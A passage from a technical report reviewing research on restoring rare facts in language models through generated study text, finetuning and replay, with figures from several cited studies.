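To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the network's hidden states at different points in a biography. The classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time right after the person's name, but almost every time just before the employer's name appeared. The model had linked Meta Platforms to all the text before it, including Anya Briar Forger's birth date and university, rather than to her name alone. A question contains only her name, so it does not supply the text the model needs to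 produce the answer.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the training text had five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and five reorderings of the same sentences gave 70%. With both changes, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography.

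This explains why repeating the original pages did so little in Lin and colleagues' experiment. If the model trains again on the one article that names the Skarvoy lighthouse's designer, it gets better at completing that article, but the link from the lighthouse to the designer, Ilse Brandvold, may stay weak. The problem is less extreme for real pages than for the invented biographies, because a fact on Wikipedia often appears elsewhere in other words. Repetition did add 293 right answers.

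Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text during pretraining because finetuning often comes too late. The success of Active Reading is consistent with this advice, because Lin and colleagues restated the missing facts at great length, while Allen-Zhu and Li's finetuning never restated the facts about the people in the test. Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that practice with questions helps. When they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

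### What makes generated text work?

Answer coverage can't explain Active Reading's lead of 15 to 18 points over generated questions and answers. Lin and colleagues took 100 test questions and had another model judge whether each method's generated text contained the answers. The generated questions and answers covered the most, and every method covered most of the answers after about 75 chunks of text per page.

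The researchers think variety explains the differences in score between methods. They measured how much wording the texts generated from one page shared, and the methods with less overlap generally scored higher. As the amount of text grew, paraphrases soon stopped helping, questions and answers levelled off later, and Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. The eight-billion-weight model did no better with text from a larger model, scoring 62.3% when a 70-billion-weight model wrote the study material and 66.3% when a model of its own size did.

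Active Reading's lead was smaller or absent in tests on other material. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods with their own, a set of seven fixed prompts based on research into human learning, using the same amount of training text for each.

| Training text | 200 Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 265 long documents (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | |
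| Generated questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% |
| Active Reading, general | 90.3% | 51.8% |
| Seven fixed prompts | 91.3% | 57.0% |

On the Wikipedia passages, all four methods came close to the 91.4% that the model scored with the passages in its prompt. Even paraphrases did, because the passages came to only about 30,000 tokens and the generated text was 4,000 times as long. On the long documents, Active Reading did slightly worse than plain questions and answers. When Tang and colleagues tested its strategies one at a time on five documents, many barely improved the model or made it worse.

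Their measurements also suggest that variety is not the whole explanation. On the Wikipedia passages, the model learned more from the generated questions and answers than from the paraphrases, even though the questions and answers were more repetitive. Questions have an advantage because they link a subject directly to an answer, as the test does.

Generated questions can also miss facts. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that when models write questions about a text, the questions concentrate on passages that recur, and adding more questions eventually stops increasing coverage. If that holds for web pages, models may never write a question about a fact that a page mentions once in passing.

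### Restoring facts from a larger set of pages

When Lin and colleagues added study text for four or sixteen times as many Wikipedia pages, recall on the 3,449 questions fell substantially, although even the larger set covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. Dilution may explain some of the drop. All the runs had about the same number of training steps, so the pages behind the test questions presumably made up a smaller share of the training.

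The next experiment kept the amount of training on those pages constant, at the equivalent of 5,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each. The researchers raised the learning rate thirtyfold, to 0.0003, because they suspected that the low rate typical of finetuning kept the model from learning many new facts. They also added increasing amounts of other text across runs, always half study text about the rest of Wikipedia and half general pretraining text. Text about the tested pages fell from 80% of the training text in a run of 6,250 steps to 2.5% in a run of 200,000.

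With the higher learning rate and little other text, the model did worse on the 3,449 questions and also on Natural Questions, another test based on Wikipedia. Both scores recovered as the share of other text grew. The score on the 3,449 questions returned to the level seen after ordinary finetuning, although the model had trained no more on the relevant pages.

The models in between still gave fluent, plausible answers. When asked who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the model whose training text was 40% about the tested pages answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year. Lin and colleagues conclude that a loss of general ability can't fully explain the drop. The error looks more like interference between similar facts, as when training on Bergadena changes the answer about Milan.

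They credit the general text with the recovery, but the experiment did not vary that text alone. The runs with more general text also had more study text about Wikipedia and lasted up to 32 times as long. The longest run therefore spread the same material about the tested pages over many more steps, which may also have helped, since Liao and colleagues found that spaced practice worked better than cramming.

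The researchers then applied the method to all of Wikipedia. They generated a trillion tokens of Active Reading text from six million articles (about 170,000 tokens per article) and combined it with a trillion tokens of general pretraining text. They trained on the mixture four times, for 8 trillion tokens in total, without giving extra weight to the tested pages. The smaller Olmo 3's entire pretraining used less text, 5.93 trillion tokens.

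The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It beat Llama 3.1 405B (17.1%) and came close to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights (24.9%), although stronger models have since scored far higher. Gains on less obscure questions were small, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA, and the model got worse at mathematics and code.

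WikiExpert's score is high for a model of its size, but far below the 66.3% that a model of the same size reached after training on only the relevant pages. Some SimpleQA questions have no Wikipedia source, which explains part of the gap. The remaining gap suggests that restoring facts gets harder as their number grows. A developer who doesn't know in advance which facts users will ask about can expect results closer to WikiExpert's.

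### Finetuning on facts the model barely knows

The facts that need restoring are ones the model recalls poorly, and training on them can damage its recall of others. To study this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the SliCK grades in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They graded a large set of questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S answered them, then finetuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

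The model learned to answer the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. When half of the examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0%, at a point where the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By the time it had learned all of them, accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described the results well:

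accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same for unknown examples. Learning an unknown half of the training set should therefore cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, exactly the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Training only on unknown facts did more damage. Accuracy on separate facts that the model had always answered correctly was 95.6% when training stopped early, but 55.8% after the model had learned every training example. Learning some unknown facts also didn't bring back others, as accuracy on unknown facts outside the training set never exceeded 3.2%. Finetuning did help with facts that the model could recall with some prompts but not others. Accuracy on these was 69.9% after training on other facts of the same kind and 60.1% after training on well-known facts.

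To protect what the model already knows, Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping finetuning early, leaving out the unknown examples, or replacing their answers with "I don't know". With the last remedy, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all questions, compared with 43.0% without it. All three remedies work by keeping the model from learning the missing facts, so none of them helps restore a fact.

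*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes a method that does both. In its experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was finetuned on 8,000 unknown facts and 8,000 known ones. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed stable when the training set contained no unknown facts. The paper attributes such losses to overlap between similar names.

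They then tried self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on the known facts, kept a frozen copy, and continued on the full set with an extra penalty:

total error = prediction error + λ × (distance from the copy's predictions).

The distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and λ, set to 1 here, is the weight of the penalty. The drop on old facts shrank to about 2 points, while the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. The feed-forward layers therefore seem essential for storing new facts, and a method that freezes them can't repair gaps in knowledge.

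Finetuning a model on facts it knows poorly teaches it worse habits than finetuning on facts it knows well, even when all the facts were in the pretraining text. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) attribute this to a shortcut. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person, or it can give a common answer such as "actor". If it has stored little about the people in the training examples, giving a common answer reduces the error more, so finetuning strengthens that shortcut for questions about anyone.

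They prove a version of this for a transformer with a single attention layer. Let S be the strength with which a subject's name points to the right answer, and A the share of attention that the model pays to the name rather than to the wording of the question. In their construction, the model answers wrongly when

A ≤ d/S,

where d is a constant. Training on weakly stored facts lowers A for all subjects, because all questions of one type share the same wording. Weakly stored facts fail first, since a small S requires a large A. The facts themselves remain in the weights, so this is another way in which training can make stored facts harder to reach.

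They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. One training set covered popular subjects and the other obscure ones, but the answers in both were always USA, soccer or actor. The test used only questions with other answers. Accuracy was 20.1% before finetuning, 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The models trained on popular subjects also put more attention on the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

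In other tests, a random half of the examples worked nearly as well as the most popular half, so a few familiar facts seem to offset much of the damage. This suggests that mixing well-known facts into the training text could help restore obscure ones, although Ghosal and colleagues trained on short questions and answers, not on the long texts of Active Reading.

### What kind of gap did training repair?

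The gains from Active Reading don't show which of the missing facts the model once knew. Lin and colleagues did not test earlier checkpoints, and they used so much text that an 18% saving like the one Zhou measured would not show up in their results.

The ranking of the methods is no better as evidence that the facts were stored but hard to reach, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied text is also what makes a new fact available for answering questions. The second test of Active Reading, on the financial filings of listed companies, had nearly the same ranking. On questions asking for information from a filing, the model scored 3.9% before training, 18.4% after repetition, about 44% after either paraphrases or questions and answers, and 66.2% after general Active Reading.

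Repetition added 8.5 points on the Wikipedia questions and 14.5 on the filings. Models have probably seen Wikipedia more often than these filings, so if traces of earlier learning made facts much easier to restore, repetition should have helped more on the Wikipedia questions. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from old traces, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty and kind.

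Some of the gain may come from practice in answering questions. The finetuning by Ghosal and colleagues more than doubled accuracy without supplying any of the tested answers, so their model must already have held many of them. Likewise, the model here may already have held some of the 3,449 answers. But practice alone probably would not restore most of them, since Gekhman and colleagues saw almost no improvement on unknown facts missing from the training set. A useful control would be to train the model on study text about unrelated pages and then ask it the same questions.

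Some generated questions must also closely resemble the test questions, because both draw on the same pages and the generator is meant to cover everything in them. A model may answer correctly because it was trained on nearly the same question. The trivia version of Active Reading also tells the generator what type of test the model will face, but this seems to have mattered little. That version scored only 3 points more than the general version on the Wikipedia questions, and about 5 points less on the filings.

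Finetuning restored the model's ability to state facts much better than its ability to use them, which is the better test. On the full set of questions about company filings, some of which require numerical and logical reasoning, the model scored 26.8% after general Active Reading. The original model scored 44.4% with the filings in its prompt.

A direct test would retrain a model on real facts that it knew at earlier checkpoints but lost by the end of pretraining and, for comparison, on facts it never learned. None of these studies includes that test, and Zhou's facts were invented. Liao and colleagues came close by training on the test passages, but that gives only an upper bound on recovery.

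## Does re-exposure push out other knowledge, and can replay prevent it?

Re-exposure can push out other knowledge, because each update that restores one fact also changes weights that other facts depend on. WikiExpert, for example, gained obscure facts but got worse at mathematics and code. The usual protection is replay, mixing earlier training data into later training. Replay preserves a model's general abilities well, but there is much less evidence that it preserves individual rare facts.

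### New facts do more damage than half-learned ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million weights on varied biographies of 64,000 invented people, then finetuned it on up to 16,000 new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

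Most of the damage seems to be in the feed-forward layers. The model's attention to people's names barely changed during finetuning, and a toy network with no attention layers showed the same collapse. Zucchet and colleagues partly blame overconfidence. A model that has learned many biographies also gives confident wrong answers about people it hasn't seen, and its old knowledge degrades during the many training steps needed to correct this. The model sometimes recovered old facts without replay, so part of the collapse may be the shared shift that hides old answers.

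In another experiment, closer to re-exposure, they trained a model on data about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the facts about the frequent people but answered about 50% of questions correctly for the others. Finetuning on the 120,000 rarer people raised accuracy on them to nearly 70% with no early collapse, while accuracy on the frequent people stayed around 99% or higher.

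Restoring partly learned facts therefore seems to push out less existing knowledge than adding new ones. But the rarer people made up 94% of the original population, so the finetuning text was very similar to the pretraining text. Repairing a few thousand gaps in a large model would require training on much narrower text.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested a near-worst case for forgetting. They taught a 1.3-billion-weight model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on Natural Questions fell by 89%, or by 71% with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

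The drop was only 11% when a memory of a million slots replaced one of the model's 22 feed-forward layers and each batch updated only the 500 slots that it used heavily and ordinary web text seldom used. This method limits interference without replay, but only in a model that already has such a layer. Ordinary finetuning did much better with more varied study text, generated from Wikipedia pages, but it still caused more forgetting than this method.

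### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, finetuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. After finetuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was as much as 3% worse at following instructions, and 2% worse on science questions, than the one from 2.3 trillion. It was only about as good as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, even though the model had kept improving throughout pretraining.

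Their explanation is that the same change to the weights does more harm the longer a model has trained. In small models, random noise of a fixed size raised perplexity more after longer pretraining, and so did finetuning at a fixed learning rate. They also analysed a simple two-layer network that learns patterns in order of strength, σ₁ first, then σ₂ and so on. Learning the nth pattern reduces the error by σₙ². Random changes to the weights, with variance γ², now disturb that pattern too, which adds 2dγ²σₙ to the error, where d is the number of inputs. The error after the disturbance therefore changes by about

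(2dγ² − σₙ) σₙ.

This is negative for strong patterns and positive once σₙ falls below 2dγ². Past that point, further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse. If rare facts behave like weak patterns, a model gains little from learning them late in pretraining unless later training barely changes the weights.

The effect appeared in the 1-billion-weight model after about 2.5 trillion tokens (roughly 2,500 per weight), but not in a 7-billion-weight OLMo after 3 trillion tokens (roughly 430 per weight). The smaller Olmo 3 falls between them, at about 850 tokens per weight. The checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight model also differed in learning rate, although the small-model experiments removed this difference. The reported drops were in instruction following, reasoning and common sense, so they don't show how many facts the longer-trained model lost.

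### Spare capacity and learning rate

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues propose a simpler reason for such losses. As a small model trains on more text, it approaches the limit of what its weights can store and then has to discard old information to take in anything new.

They demonstrated this with English and Spanish. A model with 6 million weights, trained to convergence on mixtures of the two languages, could not predict both well, and a larger share of one language worsened its predictions of the other. They then finetuned two pretrained models on Spanish while penalising changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated. The model that had seen 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The model that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

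The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty and the size of the models. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target error on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but small or heavily trained ones did not reach the target within the limit of 100 passes over the data. Among models that had reached the same error in pretraining, larger ones forgot less.

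The smaller Olmo 3 saw about a twentieth as many tokens per weight as the heavily trained model, so it may have more spare capacity. The experiment shows that limited capacity can make a model forget, but not that most large models have reached that limit. Xu and colleagues found that interference rather than limited capacity caused the forgetting in their models.

The learning rate affects forgetting even when a model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English until their error reached 3.2 nats, then finetuned them on Spanish to the same error. The models forgot least when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in finetuning. Lowering the finetuning rate helped less and less, and eventually halving it only doubled the number of steps. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate and forget little. This fits the Active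 Reading runs, where a high learning rate worked well only with much more general text.

### Replaying real or generated text

The researchers add a replay error to the training error, much as self-distillation adds its penalty. The replay error can be the ordinary prediction error on old text, or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that text are from those of a frozen copy of the model.

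They tested both on a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and finetuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With standard finetuning, the model learned the mathematics but got worse at predicting the old text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more. Replay prevented most of the forgetting, and the distance penalty worked slightly better than ordinary prediction error.

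Replay text sampled from the frozen model worked as well as text from the original corpus, which helps developers who finetune models whose pretraining data are secret. Given only the marker that opens a document, the assistant model Llama 3.2 1B wrote text much like its pretraining data, such as the start of an article about Cinderella.

They then finetuned this assistant on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting by the drop in its average accuracy on three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. The distance penalty almost eliminated this drop, whether they replaced Llama's pretraining data with generated text or with Olmo 3's pretraining data. But ordinary prediction training on the Olmo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay, presumably because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text.

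Replay can even improve performance on the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) finetuned models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, mixed with general web text. At best, adding the web text reduced the error on unseen text of the same kind as the new material by as much as 1.87 times the new material would have. Replay helped most when pretraining had contained little of that material. It also makes finetuning take 1/(1 − ρ) times as long, where ρ is the share of steps used for replay, so replaying on half the steps doubles the training time.

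### Does replay protect rare facts?

None of these results shows that replay saves a particular rare fact. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with average error and broad tests, which can hide the loss of a name. Their main experiments also used models with fewer than 50 million weights.

Generated text is unlikely to mention a rare fact. If the corpus mentions the designer of the Skarvoy lighthouse once in 10 billion tokens, and the model's samples mention her at the same rate, 10 million sampled tokens have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including her. Replaying samples that don't include her could protect her name only indirectly, by keeping the shared weights close to their old values. A model cannot generate a fact it has already lost, so replaying generated text alone can't restore it.

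A test on names in Wikipedia comes closer to measuring knowledge of facts. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on web crawls from 2013 to 2024, in date order, and compared its log perplexity with that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower figures in the table are better, and a negative figure means the model did better than the one trained on all the months together.

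| Training on each new month | Web text from earlier months | Names in unchanged Wikipedia passages | Web text from the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | 0.026 | −0.011 |
| No replay, with a learning rate that falls over the months | 0.058 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| Half of the text replayed | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Half replayed, with a falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

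Replay removed nearly all the forgetting of old web text, but the model learned the newest text somewhat less well. For the names, the losses were smaller to begin with, and lowering the learning rate helped more than replay did. Li and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the same facts again from later crawls. Even without replay, its predictions on Wikipedia passages from a given month were often best years after it had trained on that month's crawl.

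Ordinary training text may therefore already serve as replay for a well-covered fact. It doesn't help with a fact that no later page mentions, and these scores are also averages.

### Replay inside pretraining

Liao and colleagues tested replay during pretraining itself. They trained GPT-2, with about 100 million weights, on a shuffled mixture of two general text collections. After every 100 steps they added a batch of text that the model had already seen, so replay amounted to 1% of ordinary training. They chose this text in several ways:

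- **Similar text:** a search program picked earlier passages that shared words with the current batch.
- **Similar text with entities:** the program searched only passages that mentioned a named person, place or other entity.
- **Random text:** the researchers drew passages with entities at random and stopped using a passage after five replays.
- **Intensive random text:** the model trained on each random batch five times in a row.

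If the model trains f times on each replay batch and replays every T steps, the whole run takes 1 + f/T times as much compute as ordinary training. With f = 5 and T = 100, it takes 1.05 times as much.

For comparison, the researchers took the model trained without replay, trained it further on the test passages, and tested it immediately. They call this the upper bound. The test set held about 200,000 passages with entities. M_ex is the share of missing names the model supplies, and M_in is the share of following tokens it gets right.

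| Method | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy | M_ex | M_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 26.03 | 40.93% | 0.527% | 3.988% |
| Similar text | 27.95 | 40.15% | 0.459% | 3.895% |
| Similar text with entities | 28.09 | 40.13% | 0.458% | 3.941% |
| Random text | 25.79 | 41.01% | 0.550% | 3.980% |
| Intensive random text | 25.40 | 41.21% | 0.545% | 4.003% |
| Upper bound | 23.74 | 41.82% | 1.446% | 4.162% |

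Choosing text to replay by similarity made every score worse. Liao and colleagues suspect that the method replayed some passages far too often and neglected others. Random replay helped slightly on three of the four measures, and the intensive version helped on all four.

The model supplied about 1,055 names without replay, 1,100 with random replay, and 2,890 right after training on the test passages. Random replay therefore closed only about 2% of the gap, and that gain of 45 names may be due to chance, because a count near 1,000 varies by about 32 through sampling alone. Intensive replay raised M_ex for places from 0.334% to 0.478%, lowered it for organisations, and left it practically unchanged for people (0.353% and 0.354%).

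Such sparse replay was unlikely to do much more, because with only 1% of the text replayed, the model never saw most of the test passages a second time. Scoring the replayed passages separately would have shown whether replay restores the facts it covers, but the published scores combine them with all the others.

Intensive replay also had 5% more training than the run without replay. A fairer comparison would have given the run without replay 5% more new text. An earlier trial with the larger GPT-2 XL has the same problem: replay with 10% more training lowered perplexity from 304 to 281.

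GPT-2 is also a poor guide to how much replay would help a modern model. Even right after training on the test passages, it supplied the missing name for only 1.4% of them. On MMLU, a test of knowledge with four options per question, it scored 23.2% without replay and 23.0% with it, below the 25% expected from guessing. It was trained on roughly 600 tokens per weight, not far from the smaller Olmo 3's 850, so its small size is a bigger problem than its amount of training. Chang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that larger models gain more from each exposure, so one replay might restore more in a model with billions of weights, though only for the passages it repeats.

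The experiment gives some reason to prefer random replay to this kind of similarity search, but not a useful estimate of how many facts replay would keep a large model from forgetting.

### What developers do late in training

Developers often show models selected text again near the end of training, mostly to improve skills. Many now finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training or annealing, in which they lower the learning rate and switch to a chosen mixture of text. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, models' error fell much faster while the learning rate was decaying, so text shown in that period had more effect, which helps explain the timing. For mathematics, lowering the rate only over the last tenth of training helped as much as using 28 times the mathematics text while lowering the rate throughout.

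The mixture for OLMo 2 includes filtered web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer posts, instruction examples and mathematics. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the Wikipedia text is the same as in pretraining, so seeing it again at the end in effect gives it extra weight. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mixture significantly improved results on many benchmarks.

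Later mixtures focus more on skills. Ettinger and colleagues' mixture for Olmo 3 includes instruction examples, worked reasoning and large amounts of synthetic mathematics. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on this mixture and on two variants with more science and reasoning material, then averaging the weights of the three resulting models.

Some recipes still include factual text in the final stage of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a final stage that drops lower-quality web pages. Academic text and wikis make up about 6% of its mixture, alongside large amounts of code, mathematics and instruction examples. By contrast, the Loopie models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) make four passes over 570 billion tokens of good web text, then switch to a mixture of mostly instruction examples, reasoning, code and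 synthetic text, with only 2% ordinary web pages.

The accounts of these stages present them as ways to improve data quality, benchmark results, mathematics, code or reasoning, and none measures how many facts the model gained or lost. Benchmark totals don't show this either, since they combine gains with losses. The German and English mixture also includes paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests, so better scores on those tests may partly reflect practice.

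Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math lost more answers than it gained, which suggests that a late training stage devoted to one skill can make a model forget facts. If a model also forgets documents over the course of such a stage, as Banaei and colleagues found, a second pass over Wikipedia should help more near the end of the stage than at the beginning.

Late exposure may also be a poor substitute for better coverage earlier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models trained on a specialised domain during pretraining with models trained on it only later. The models trained on it early did better however much general text the researchers replayed, and their advantage was largest for domains that were scarce in the pretraining mix. The experiment tested whole domains, but rare facts are also scarce in pretraining data, so adding more pages about them during pretraining may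 work better than trying to restore them afterwards.
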